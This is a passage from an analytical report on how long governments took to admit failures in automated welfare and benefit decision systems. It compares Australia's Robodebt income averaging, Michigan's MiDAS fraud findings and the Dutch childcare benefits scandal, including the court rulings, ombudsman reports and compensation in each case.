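Complaining in public had meanwhile become riskier. Tudge used information about benefit recipients to answer stories in the media, which the Commission called an abuse of his power. He also made some improvements to the system, including a manual step before the program could average anyone's income. From February to August 2017 the department suspended averaging for people who had received a first letter but had not finished the review, and then resumed it.

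The budget helps to explain the delay. Moynihan gives the scheme's savings target as $4.77 billion, and in December 2016 the government had just counted on further savings from welfare checks in its plan to balance the budget. Admitting the error would have meant losing future income and repaying the money already collected, an amount that rose every month. Ismay had seen a similar problem at the Post Office, where doubting the system would have called past convictions into question.

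The Royal Commission judged that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised Robodebt at the beginning of 2017, when its unfairness and probable illegality became apparent. In its response, the Australian Government notes that most of the people targeted under Robodebt were targeted after that point. The government carried out 681,292 reviews under the renamed program from early 2017 onwards.

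### An ombudsman's report that prolonged the scheme

The Commonwealth Ombudsman reacted quickly. A former official of that office testified that complaints about social security almost doubled between October and December 2016. In January 2017 the Ombudsman opened an investigation on its own initiative. But its investigators had to get their facts from the two departments, so they faced the problem that Lupia and McCubbins saw in asking an agency about itself.

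In early 2017, Social Services went back to the lawyer who had approved its 2014 legal advice and obtained a second advice that contradicted the first. The Royal Commission found that the second advice was wrong and that a more senior official had put pressure on the lawyer. The department sent both advices to the Ombudsman and said that Human Services had adjusted its plan after the earlier objection, but Human Services had not done so.

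The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 criticised how the department had introduced the scheme and recommended improvements, but did not declare averaging unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) summarises the report as determining that the scheme was consistent with legislation and policy. According to LSJ, however, the Ombudsman's findings did not deal with legality, because the departments had misled the investigators and the office's own procedures were weak. Ministers treated the report as an endorsement, and they and their departments cited it for years as independent proof that nothing was wrong, much as the Post Office had cited its victory over Castleton.

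Other outsiders came closer to identifying the fault but had less effect. In June 2017 a Senate committee questioned the scheme's legality and recommended putting it on hold, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Learning from the failures of Robodebt*. The next month the barrister Peter Hanks explained to a conference of administrative lawyers why the legislation did not allow averaged debts. Lawyers from both departments were in the audience. The chief counsel of Human Services dismissed his argument in her report on it to Campbell.

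### Tribunal losses without an appeal

People who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions in two tiers. Bill Shorten, a later minister, says in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP* that from 2016 some first-tier members questioned whether averaging could establish a debt. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, held explicitly that it could not, in the first of his five such decisions.

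When Human Services lost a case, it cancelled or recalculated that person's debt, did not appeal, and went on averaging everyone else's income. The Royal Commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning", as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reported. The tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions on social security, so other people with the same kind of debt, and any lawyers they had, could not read what Carney had written. An appeal to the second tier would have put the argument on the public record. Many people inside the department did not know the argument either. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran its internal reviews, admitted to the Commission that she had never read the 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

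A department does not have to accept every tribunal member's view of the law, and members sometimes contradict one another. Human Services could have believed in good faith that Carney was mistaken, but the ordinary way to find out was to appeal. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes a Federal Court judge who wrote in 2021 that the Commonwealth could have spared many people hardship if it had either heeded the tribunal or appealed to a court. Because it did neither, the department could lose case after case without having to defend averaging in public.

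In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave Social Services draft advice that the Act did not allow debts based on averaged income alone. The department never asked for a final version, so officials could regard the matter as unsettled. According to Greggery, departments made a practice of leaving legal advice in draft if it seemed to go against them. The Ombudsman also raised the question of legality again in 2018, and officials answered that averaging relied on the best available evidence. In the same year a new secretary of Human Services raised her own doubts with the department's chief counsel, but the scheme continued for more than another year.

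### Two test cases

In February 2019 Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service, challenged the scheme in the Federal Court on behalf of Madeleine Masterton, a university student. It asked the court to rule on whether averaging was lawful. After both sides had filed their evidence, Human Services accepted that it had counted some of her income twice and cut her debt to about $700. It then reduced the debt to zero, so the government's lawyers could then argue that a ruling would serve no purpose.

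Victoria Legal Aid brought a second case for Deanna Amato, whose debt the department could not reduce to zero by recalculating it. With a hearing approaching, the government asked the Solicitor-General, its most senior legal adviser after the Attorney-General, whether it could win. In September 2019 he advised that debts based only on averaging did not comply with the legislation. On 19 November Human Services told its staff to stop raising such debts. The responsible minister, Stuart Robert, called the change a refinement. On 27 November the government agreed to court orders declaring that Amato's debt had no valid basis.

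The Solicitor-General reached much the same conclusion as the government's own lawyers had in 2014, and the government acted on it within about two months. Neither the law nor the arithmetic had changed since 2014. The difference was that in late 2019 the government faced a claimant whose case it could not avoid, and a judge would soon decide the question.

### Where to start and stop the clock

The best date for the acknowledgement is November 2019, when the court made its orders. The government conceded the case for a reason that applied to every debt based on averaging alone, and it had just stopped using the method. The orders cancelled only one person's debt, though, and the minister was still playing down the wider change. A reader who wants a more explicit admission could use 29 May 2020, when the government promised to refund the money it had collected through averaged debts, or June,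 when Morrison, by then Prime Minister, apologised in parliament for any hurt or harm. The apology alone would not count, because it was for people's distress, but together with the refunds it left little doubt about what the government was admitting.

The starting date matters more.

| Start of the count | Delay to the court orders of November 2019 | Delay to the apology of June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
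| Pilot begins, April 2015 | 4 years 7 months | 5 years 2 months |
| Rosemary Gay's debt notice, September 2016 | 3 years 2 months | 3 years 9 months |
| Public outcry, December 2016 | 2 years 11 months | 3 years 6 months |

The first complaint may not have come on any of these dates. Someone must have complained about an averaged debt from the scheme after the pilot began and before the tribunal's doubts of 2016, but no firmly dated complaint from that period is available. The delay was therefore between roughly three and four and a half years. Counting from December 2016 gives the shortest delay, which is also the hardest for the government to dispute, because its ministers were by then answering the complaints on television.

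Most of the wait was acceptance delay, whether the count starts at the pilot or at the public outcry. Social Services had legal advice about the method before the pilot, and a minister had signed a brief about it, so on a strict reading the detection delay was zero. A reading more favourable to the government could date detection to 23 January 2017, since the early advice concerned a proposal and people outside Human Services may have believed that officials had since fixed it. By that date, the chief counsel of the department running the scheme had both a flood of complaints and a written opinion that averaging was unlawful. On this reading, detection took about a month from the outcry, or a year and nine months from the pilot, and acceptance took another two years and ten months.

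### Refunds, findings against individuals and new rules

The government repaid $746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. In November 2020, on the day a class action was due to go to trial, it settled for a further $112 million in compensation. The Royal Commission later uncovered evidence the claimants had lacked when they settled, and their lawyers went back to court. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million, subject to the court's approval.

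Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate them and opened its inquiry only in April 2025. In March 2026, nine years after the Ombudsman's investigation, it found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the 2015 budget proposal. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because key statements would not be admissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak. It cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, of corrupt conduct.

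Several of the Royal Commission's recommendations relate directly to the delay in admitting that the scheme was wronging people. It said departments should finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they did not. The tribunal's successor should publish first-tier decisions that raise important points of social security law, and departments should bring significant rulings to their most senior officials. Officials should have a statutory duty to help the Ombudsman. In November 2023, the government accepted 56 recommendations in full or in principle. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has since carried out those on budget proposals and on dealings with the Ombudsman.

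Progress on general rules for automated decisions has been slower. The Royal Commission called for a consistent legal framework, with a clear route to review, plain explanations on departmental websites and published business rules. It also suggested a body to audit such systems. In January 2026 the Information Commissioner reported on 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. In October the Ombudsman found that the agency behind an aged care assessment tool had also not carried out the Royal Commission's recommendations on transparency, as UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reported.

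In July 2026 the government announced that it would regulate automated decisions, with the Attorney-General leading the work (iTnews, *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill in September. It would require agencies to tell people when a system had made a decision about them, explain the grounds and guarantee a right to review. These duties would mainly help people to detect a fault. Robodebt's victims had a right to review, and some used it and won, but the scheme continued.

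The Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research body, went further in its report *Computer Says No*, published on 5 November 2026. Its eight recommendations include compulsory audits, a public register of automated systems and an independent regulator with powers to investigate. An independent auditor with such powers would not have had to rely on the departments' own account of averaging, as the Ombudsman did in 2017. When the report came out, Chaney's bill was still before the House of Representatives. The Attorney-General's Department had finished consulting the public in January 2025 but had not said when it would publish a draft of its framework, according to *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a report by the Vietnamese news outlet Tin Tức.

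## MiDAS in Michigan: stopped before it was admitted

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), a $47 million program, to decide claims in October 2013. Robodebt spread a year's pay evenly over fortnights and turned the result into a debt; the agency used MiDAS to spread a quarter's pay over weeks, and could accuse a worker of fraud if the result did not match what the worker had reported. The agency stopped letting the program decide fraud cases alone in August 2015, but nobody in charge apologised until January 2017. In between, the state kept collecting money from people the program had already accused.

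### From a mismatch to a fraud finding

Judge David Lawson describes how MiDAS identified supposed fraud in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The program compared what employers said they had paid with what unemployed people had told the agency. When the two disagreed, it sent the worker a multiple-choice questionnaire. People who dealt with the agency online had ten days to answer, and those who used paper had fourteen. If no answer arrived in time, the program recorded that the person had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. It did the same for certain answers, even if the person also said that any false information was unintentional. Fraud depends on intent, which the program had no way of assessing. Lawson called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed fixed rules supplied by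 the agency and coded by a software company, FAST Enterprises.

Averaging created many of the mismatches, as it had created false debts under Robodebt. The plaintiffs said MiDAS averaged wages even for people who had truthfully reported weeks without income, according to an earlier ruling by Lawson, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan). A woman who earned all her pay in January and claimed benefits in February and March therefore appeared to have hidden wages.

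The agency's consultants, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended averaging when the employer did not respond and the worker had no credible figures. They had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the penalty seemed too harsh. But they wanted an examiner to review each of the program's proposed findings, and they wanted the questionnaire to make clear that it was about fraud and that people had to complete it. The agency's new questionnaire made neither point clear, and it dropped the old form's warning that failing to respond would lead to a fraud finding.

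The agency demanded the benefits back with interest and a penalty, which was four times the overpayment unless the sum was under $500. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the case, faced a demand for $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380. People had 30 days to appeal. After that, the program sent a demand for payment and arranged to intercept their tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took money from their wages. Michigan Public (2015) reported that it did not need to go to court first.

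### Why so few people appealed

The agency posted many of its questionnaires and findings to the online accounts people had used to claim benefits, and those who had since found work had no reason to log in again. The program also searched claims going back six years, to 2007, so it accused many people who had stopped claiming long before.

Teddy Broe drew benefits in 2013. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency ruled against him on 15 July 2014, but he was no longer using the account it had sent the notices to. He wrote to appeal in April 2015. The agency took his tax refunds in May and at first rejected the appeal as too late. It decided in his favour in November and later returned the money. Jason Doss learned of his penalty from a reduced paycheck in March 2015, according to Bridge Michigan. Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff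 in the *Cahoo* case, had moved house, and several of the agency's letters to her came back undelivered. The agency still collected $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages between May 2014 and July 2016.

Claimants were supposed to read their messages and keep their addresses up to date, as both Cahoo and Mendyk conceded in court. Cahoo had deleted some of the agency's e-mails because she was no longer seeking benefits. This counts against them and explains why they did not answer, but carelessness with e-mail is not evidence of fraud. The notices also did not mention that a person with a good reason could appeal late.

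People could not complain about an accusation they had not seen, so many first complaints must date from the day the state took their money. In Broe's case that was about ten months after the finding, though he had written a few weeks earlier. Anyone who had neither a refund nor wages to seize could remain unaware for years. The state's Auditor General later found that about 90 per cent of calls to the unemployment line went unanswered in one period of 2014, according to Michigan House Democrats. It is impossible to tell from those unanswered calls what people wanted to report.

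The low number of appeals could have misled officials into thinking that most of the accused accepted the fraud findings. The state's final count, in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), lists 4,955 fraud cases resolved by appeal and 62,784 in which the person had not appealed. Even if the 8,500 or so cases that the agency withdrew from the appeal judges in August 2015 are counted as appeals, appeals make up at most a fifth of all cases. When staff finally reviewed the 62,784 unappealed findings, they reversed about 70 per cent of them.

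### Warnings in 2014 and 2015

The earliest dated sign of a complaint is a ruling of 29 April 2014 on an appeal by Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, against a fraud finding. Judge Winston Wheaton cancelled the finding and blamed "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". Kester had told the agency that he had quit his job. Its representative confirmed this at the hearing and conceded that there had been no fraud. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes several such rulings. In July 2014 another judge wrote that MiDAS could not read the information claimants had supplied. In January 2015 a third judge explained that faxed documents went into an archive the program could not read.

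The consultants similarly warned the agency in May 2014 that, for cases carried over from its old computer, the documents behind the claim were often no longer available. Internal e-mails that a journalist obtained under the freedom of information law show early concerns about the system and failures in cases against employers over unpaid unemployment tax (Michigan Public's *Report reveals problems with state unemployment insurance software before fraud scandal* (2017)). But each appeal ruling cancelled only one finding, as each ruling against Robodebt had cancelled only one debt, and the program went on issuing others.

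The number of fraud accusations was an ambiguous warning. The agency established more than 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, which Michigan Public put at over five times the yearly average. Steve Gray, who directed a University of Michigan law clinic for unemployed people, found that the 2014 figure was roughly double that of 2012. State officials said that MiDAS was saving money and rooting out fraud, and catching more real fraud would also have raised the number. The results of appeals could have shown whether the accusations were sound. Gray said in Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* that judges dismissed almost every case he had seen reach a hearing, often after the agency had found no evidence of fraud. He had tried to contact the agency and received no reply, so he and a colleague reported their concerns to the U.S. Department of Labor.

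The backlog of all unemployment appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). In 2015, the station broadcast a series of reports on people wrongly accused, and the United Auto Workers union, the Sugar Law Center in Detroit and several claimants sued in federal court.

The agency also had money at stake. According to the Detroit Free Press' *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* (2017), the agency's penalties and interest account grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to about $160 million in December 2016, largely from people accused of fraud. An honest review was bound to be expensive, though no document shows that officials ignored the warnings for that reason.

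### Switched off, then defended

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings around 7 August 2015. Its director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, ordered the change after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often, according to a later ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. In September a Labor Department official warned her that an automated system must not decide that someone had committed fraud. She replied that her staff had spent countless hours searching the rules and had found no such limit. In November the department formally found that the agency had breached federal regulations, and the agency disputed that too.

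Moffett-Massey may have sincerely thought that the practice was lawful but worked badly. She also had reason to be careful, because lawyers suing the agency could have used a written concession against it.

The public found out gradually. In autumn 2015 the agency said that employees would start to double-check the program's findings, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). A spokesperson told a local station that staff had reviewed most of the 8,500 withdrawn cases and confirmed fraud in only 8 per cent. The Guardian's *Inside Michigan's faulty unemployment system that hit thousands with fraud* (2016) reported that the state disclosed in a January 2016 court filing that it had ended the automatic findings altogether. The state disclosed this to argue that the federal lawsuit no longer had a purpose. Australia's lawyers later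 tried much the same argument after reducing Madeleine Masterton's debt to zero.

The Auditor General published an audit of MiDAS on 5 February 2016. The Associated Press (2017) reported that when people appealed against a computer's finding of fraud, judges upheld it in 8 per cent of cases, dismissed it in 64 per cent and sent it back to the agency in 22 per cent. The agency replied that it agreed "in general" with the audit and had already begun making improvements. In April the auditors added that the agency needed to explain its accusations better.

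In May 2016 Sander Levin, who represented part of Michigan in Congress, demanded that the state review every fraud finding since the program's launch and repay anyone it had wronged. He warned that the state could otherwise lose federal money. Michigan Public's *Rep. Levin* reports that the governor's office said state law did not allow it to reopen cases more than a year old. Levin replied that the Labor Department had already told the state that this limit did not apply to cases handled in violation of federal rules. John Philo of the Sugar Law Center doubted that much had changed even for new cases. He had seen dozens of hearings at which the employee who had signed the accusation told the judge it had no basis.

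Switching off the automatic findings did not cancel the old ones. Mendyk's payments continued for almost a year after August 2015, and Doss was still losing part of his wages in early 2017. On 4 January 2017, weeks after the state's review showed how unreliable the findings were, the agency asked a bankruptcy court not to release Cahoo from her debt, arguing that she had committed fraud. It issued a new decision in her case about a month later.

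### What the 93 per cent measures

The state's review became public in December 2016, sixteen months after the automatic findings ended. Staff had re-examined 22,427 cases, upheld 1,462 fraud findings and overturned 20,965, an error rate of 93 per cent. The computer had decided all these cases without staff involvement, so the rate does not apply to the roughly 50,000 accusations as a whole. The state then began reviewing about 28,000 cases that the computer had flagged and in which employees had played some part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the results for the first half, and the Talent Investment Agency published final figures for both groups in August.

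| Results published | Who had decided the cases | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017 | Computer with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017 | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017 | Computer with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The error rate for the computer alone fell because the state had by then reviewed almost twice as many such cases, and the added findings were wrong somewhat less often. The rate was much lower in cases that involved staff, but nearly half of those findings were still wrong. Employees could use the same decision rules as the program, so involving a person did not always add a second opinion.

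A reversal meant that the state no longer alleged fraud. The Talent Investment Agency said that in most of the reversed cases the person had been overpaid but had not intended to cheat. That may be true of many, but averaging was the reason for 72 per cent of the reversals reported in May. In those cases the agency had no weekly wage records to show that the person had worked while claiming, so it had not proved the overpayment either.

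### Dating the admission

When the figures came out in December 2016, the agency's spokesman said it had "already made some changes" and welcomed a bill to put them into law (Michigan Public (2016)). On 5 January 2017 Wanda Stokes, head of the Talent Investment Agency, which oversaw the unemployment office, moved Moffett-Massey to another post. On 27 January Stokes told the Associated Press that "it shouldn't have happened" and apologised to the people accused.

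The acknowledgement is best dated from her apology. It could instead be dated from the agency's own 8 per cent figure of autumn 2015 or its general agreement with the auditors in February 2016, either of which would shorten the delay by about a year. But in those months the agency was telling the Labor Department that it had broken no rule, and it had not offered to review the old cases.

The acknowledgement delay was two years and nine months, counted from Kester's ruling. Kester must have appealed before the ruling, so the true figure is a little longer, though it cannot exceed three years and four months, the time from the launch to the acknowledgement. Detection ended in August 2015 at the latest, when the director acted on her staff's warnings. If it ended then, detection took a year and three months and acceptance about a year and a half. Someone with authority may have known earlier.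 Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that the advice "went unheeded", but it is unclear from the evidence when he gave it or to which director. Moffett-Massey testified that she had been unaware of any problem beyond an occasional "hiccup".

### Damages and new rules

The federal lawsuit stopped the collections. On 11 January 2017 a judge approved an agreement requiring the state to suspend them by late February, except in cases where an employee had individually reviewed the case, confirmed the fraud and sent a new notice. Two days earlier Governor Rick Snyder had signed a law that requires a person to verify every fraud finding and cut how far back the agency can look from six years to three. The same day, he signed another law that used $10 million from the fund holding the penalties to help balance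 the state budget.

Compensation took much longer. Grant Bauserman saw his December 2014 notices, which demanded $19,910, and protested on time. The agency seized his tax refund anyway in June 2015. He filed a class action on 9 September. Three weeks later the agency declared its findings against him void, and it then returned his money. The state argued that the claims were too late because the six-month deadline ran from the agency's notices. The Michigan Court of Appeals agreed in 2017. Under that rule, people who never saw a notice could have lost the right to sue before they knew they had been accused. The Michigan Supreme Court reversed the ruling in 2019 and held that the six months ran from the seizure of the money.

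In July 2022 the same court ruled 4–3 that people could claim damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process, meaning fair notice and a hearing. Two of the three dissenting judges thought only the legislature could create such a claim. The third objected to the majority's new test and would have refused damages in this case under an older one. The case could have covered as many as 40,000 people, according to Michigan Public's *State Supreme Court says victims of jobless benefits system failure can seek* (2022). The state settled for $20 million with the approval of the Court of Claims, according to press reports collected by the AI Incident Database. That is $500 per person before legal costs if all 40,000 shared it.

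Cahoo and her fellow plaintiffs had less success in their separate federal suit against individual officials. In June 2023 an appeal court ruled for Moffett-Massey and Geskey because the remaining plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures broke any clearly established law (Sutton (2023), in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*). That December, the agency was still promising to replace the "antiquated" computer system it had inherited from Snyder's time (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023), *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed in*).

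## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: five years or more, admitted in parts

The Dutch childcare benefit, run by the Benefits department of the Belastingdienst (the Dutch tax administration), went wrong in three ways, and the government admitted them one at a time. In a fraud investigation called CAF 11, officials stopped payments to all the customers of one childminding agency. Under the "all or nothing" rule, parents who had made a small error had to repay a whole year's benefit. A risk-scoring model also helped choose whose claims the staff checked.

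### A rule, an investigation and a model

Parents receive the benefit in advance and put it, along with some of their own money, towards a nursery or childminder. According to the Belasting & Douane Museum's *The Childcare Benefit Scandal*, the new department had 600 employees to pay out about six million benefits for childcare, rent and healthcare. Its computer system was inadequate, and in 2006 almost a million people waited months for their money. Politicians then pressed the department to pay first and check later. Some checks came years later, and meanwhile the system copied wrong data from one year's claim to the next. In 2008 it turned out that half of all applicants had received too much.

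How much a family had to give back depended on the all or nothing rule. Take parents whose childcare cost €12,000 in a year, of which the benefit covered €10,000. They can prove that they paid €11,500. A proportional rule would cut the benefit by the unpaid share of the costs:

€10,000 × 500 / 12,000 = €417.

The department instead set their entitlement at zero and demanded the full €10,000. In one real case, the parent had left a total of €115 unpaid in 2013.

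The rule came from reading two statutes together. The Childcare Act required parents to pay a contribution, and the department took this to mean that anyone who had not paid in full was entitled to nothing. A general law on benefits, the Awir, obliged it to reclaim any benefits paid without entitlement. A program could carry out both steps, but officials had chosen the reading, and a clerk applying it by hand would have reached the same €10,000.

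CAF 11 was mostly the work of people. In 2013 news broke that criminals had registered Bulgarians at Dutch addresses to claim benefits. The museum puts this fraud at 0.05 per cent of benefits paid, but it caused an uproar, and the tax administration set up a team to pursue "facilitators", intermediaries who helped others to cheat. One suspect was Dadim, a childminding agency in Eindhoven. The local health service had reported concerns about its childminders since 2011, so the suspicion had some basis.

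The team's weekly reports appear in a briefing file for Prime Minister Mark Rutte, published by Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's publication service. In late 2013 the officials planned to stop benefits en masse for the customers of one childcare agency. It would be up to customers to come forward if they could prove a mistake, which the officials thought unlikely. In another case they planned to judge everyone from a sample of 20 files. At a management meeting in February 2014, officials discussed the possibility that a fifth of such an agency's customers had done nothing wrong. One official later testified that he had raised this as a warning.

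The department began using the risk-scoring model in the same period. The model was used to find people with a "high-risk profile", and its results helped determine whose claims an employee would check further. Staff could stop the benefit at once, ask for documents without saying which ones, and apply the all-or-nothing rule to any gap they found, so a check could harm an honest family rather than just take up its time.

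### How far a computer was to blame

Academic and press accounts often describe the scandal as one in which an algorithm falsely accused tens of thousands of parents. Some official statements support this description. In November 2019 the cabinet named three causes of what happened in CAF 11, one of which was the design of the benefits system as an automated mass process with little or no room for individual treatment. Menno Snel, then the state secretary responsible, later testified that the department had become a "factory" without "a drop of humanity", according to DutchNews' *Renske Leijten*. When the government paused collecting debts from affected parents on 5 November 2019, the department still deducted debts from that month's benefits because it could not undo the processing run in time.

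A committee under the former minister Piet Hein Donner found hardly any decision in CAF 11 that was irregular in itself, apart from stopping benefits for the whole group. The harm came from many small steps by officials who assumed that they were dealing with fraudsters. Unlike in MiDAS, where nobody read anything, these officials asked for more papers than usual and searched them for the slightest defect. If a first reading gave no reason to refuse the benefit, they often read the papers again.

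Some written instructions, though, worked much like a program. Parents in debt could normally pay what they could afford for 24 months, and the state in effect forgave the rest. It refused this arrangement to anyone it labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence. Staff automatically applied that label to parents whose debts exceeded a fixed sum, €10,000 in the briefing file's example and €3,000 according to DutchNews. An internal investigation in 2020 found the label unjustified in 96 per cent of cases.

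The all-or-nothing rule probably caused most of the financial damage, so the phrase "algorithm scandal" puts too much of the blame on the software. If the department had picked families without the model, the rule would have ruined those families instead. An unfairly chosen family would have lost some time and perhaps a few hundred euros if the rule had not existed. But the selection still determined which families suffered. DutchNews reports that the vast majority of them had dual nationality, and that the privacy regulator found the tax administration had illegally kept records of second nationalities. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that several government services had treated nationality as a risk factor, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*.

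### CAF 11 before the admission, 2014 to 2018

In July 2014 the department decided to end the childcare benefit of about 232 Dadim families from 1 September, before establishing whether they were entitled to it. Staff assessed the parents' evidence that autumn. According to the Officiële bekendmakingen timeline *Wat is er gebeurd rondom CAF/toeslagen?*, officials weighed the results in February 2015 and concluded that the agency was not a fraud case.

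This did not help the parents, because the department had refused their benefits over gaps in their paperwork, and few families' paperwork could have passed such a check. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the agency, had started fighting for them in 2014. Objections took far longer than the law allowed, and the department told the staff handling them to contact the colleagues who had made the original decision. In 2016 it ended its practice of stopping benefits before completing its checks, but it left the old decisions in place.

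On 8 March 2017 González Pérez won a case at the Council of State, whose judicial division is the highest court for most disputes with the administration. The judges held that the department should not have stopped a whole group's payments without examining each family. They added that it could not blame parents for failing to pay a childminder after it had cut off their money. That month Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the department, wrote a memo saying that stopping the payments was unlawful and recommending that the parents be compensated as a group. The management team chose to reassess their cases instead. Palmen later moved to another department, and her memo did not become public until October 2020.

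In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report whose title translates as "No power play, but fair play". He found the treatment disproportionately harsh and recommended apologies and compensation. Eric Wiebes, then state secretary, wrote on his officials' briefing memo that the balance between fighting fraud and caring for honest people had been wrong. Pieter Omtzigt, a member of parliament, asked the first parliamentary questions about the case that September.

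For the next year and a half the government conceded small points. In November 2017 the head of the tax administration wrote to the Ombudsman that the balance had tipped too far. In May 2018 all the parents who had lodged objections received apologies, but Snel proposed no compensation scheme. In October he told parliament that the department had stopped the benefits too quickly, managed its records badly and kept parents poorly informed. He offered €500 for every half-year beyond two years that an objection took, so in effect the government was apologising for a slow procedure. From late 2018 Jan Kleinnijenhuis of the newspaper Trouw and Pieter Klein of the broadcaster RTL Nieuws published a series of revelations about the department, and in March 2019 parliament held its first full debate on the affair.

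### The court that upheld the rule

The all-or-nothing rule had caused trouble much earlier. In 2009 Ms Gonçalves Tavares, a single mother of three, received a demand for €125,000 after a fraudulent organisation looked after her children. In 2010 the press took up the case of De Appelbloesem, an agency that had advertised free childcare. Its customers had to repay everything, even if they had acted in good faith, because they had made no contribution. Members of parliament asked the government to pursue the agency instead. The minister of social affairs answered that applicants were responsible for their own claims and could sue the agency.

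Parents challenged the rule in court and lost. The Council of State upheld it in December 2012, in an Appelbloesem case, and again in 2016, when it held that the department could not take into account even costs that a parent had demonstrably paid. The CAF 11 ruling of March 2017 condemned the group stop but left the rule in place.

The legislation did not expressly rule out a proportional benefit. In a 2009 draft, the state's own lawyer advised that a softer reading was defensible. That advice concerned agencies offering free care, where strictness seems fairly reasonable, but the department was just as strict with families who had missed part of a payment. The law professor Marseille told a parliamentary committee in 2020 that the Awir left no discretion over recovery, but that the childcare legislation left some over the entitlement itself. If a parent could not account for a fifth of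 the money, the department did not have to set the entitlement at zero. He thought that after so many rulings in the department's favour, officials had no "mental space" left for another reading.

Several people did try to change it:

- In 2012 the state secretary for finance, Frans Weekers, decided to reclaim only the missing contribution in some cases. He reversed this after talks with the social affairs ministry and the December ruling.
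- In September 2014 the Benefits department's managers decided to allow proportional benefits where a case called for it. They dropped the plan five months later because it anticipated a decision by the minister of social affairs.
- Officials at that ministry worked on a note about the problem until April 2015, and nothing suggests that the minister ever received it.
- In January 2016 Wiebes wrote in a margin that he still thought it reasonable to collect only the contribution. His official answer to parliament was that he had no power to do so.

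Parliament also voted down a motion to spare the customers of another fraudulent provider, De Parel. Everyone could blame someone else. The department could cite the court's rulings and the ministry's instructions, ministers could cite the statute, and the judges could cite an interpretation that the department and the ministry both defended.

The Australian department had avoided a binding ruling on averaging by not appealing against its tribunal losses. In the Dutch case, the highest court available to the parents did rule, and it upheld the faulty reading of the law. Judges in the Horizon trials had made a different mistake, presuming that a computer had its facts right. A Dutch official with doubts in 2013 or 2016 therefore had a better excuse for doing nothing than one in Australia or Britain. The tax administration's record in court could also seem reassuring. In July 2019 Dutch ministers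 discussed its success in 80 per cent of cases, but concluded that the law was too harsh for the practice to continue.

In April 2019 the Council of State made a narrow exception for the parent with €115 unpaid. On 23 October it abandoned the rule and held that the department had to consider whether the consequences for a parent were proportionate. In 2021 its judges reviewed their own conduct and apologised. They concluded that they "could and should have changed this approach earlier" and that they had failed to give parents the legal protection they were owed.

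### The smallest group first

On three days in May 2019 the director of the Benefits department met parents from CAF 11. In early June she reported to Snel that her organisation had had tunnel vision and had not assessed these people fairly. Officials had also gone back to the original documents and found the signs of fraud weaker than they had thought. On 11 June Snel told parliament that he regretted the situation and wanted to put it right, and he suspended forced collection. In a debate on 4 July he called the department's conduct unlawful.

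Donner's committee published an interim report on 14 November 2019, covering only CAF 11. It found what it called institutional bias, and found that the usual objections and appeals had given parents little or no protection against it. The next day the cabinet accepted the findings, promised compensation and announced changes to the law. It paid 280 parents before Christmas. Snel resigned on 18 December after losing parliament's confidence.

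Parents outside CAF 11 had to wait. When the cabinet first agreed in June to help the Dadim families, it also wanted to avoid setting a precedent. In July ministers heard that the other fraud investigations did not seem directly comparable. At the end of October, a week after the Council of State abandoned the rule, officials advised Rutte to support Snel in not reopening old cases, because doing so would be unworkable and set a far-reaching precedent.

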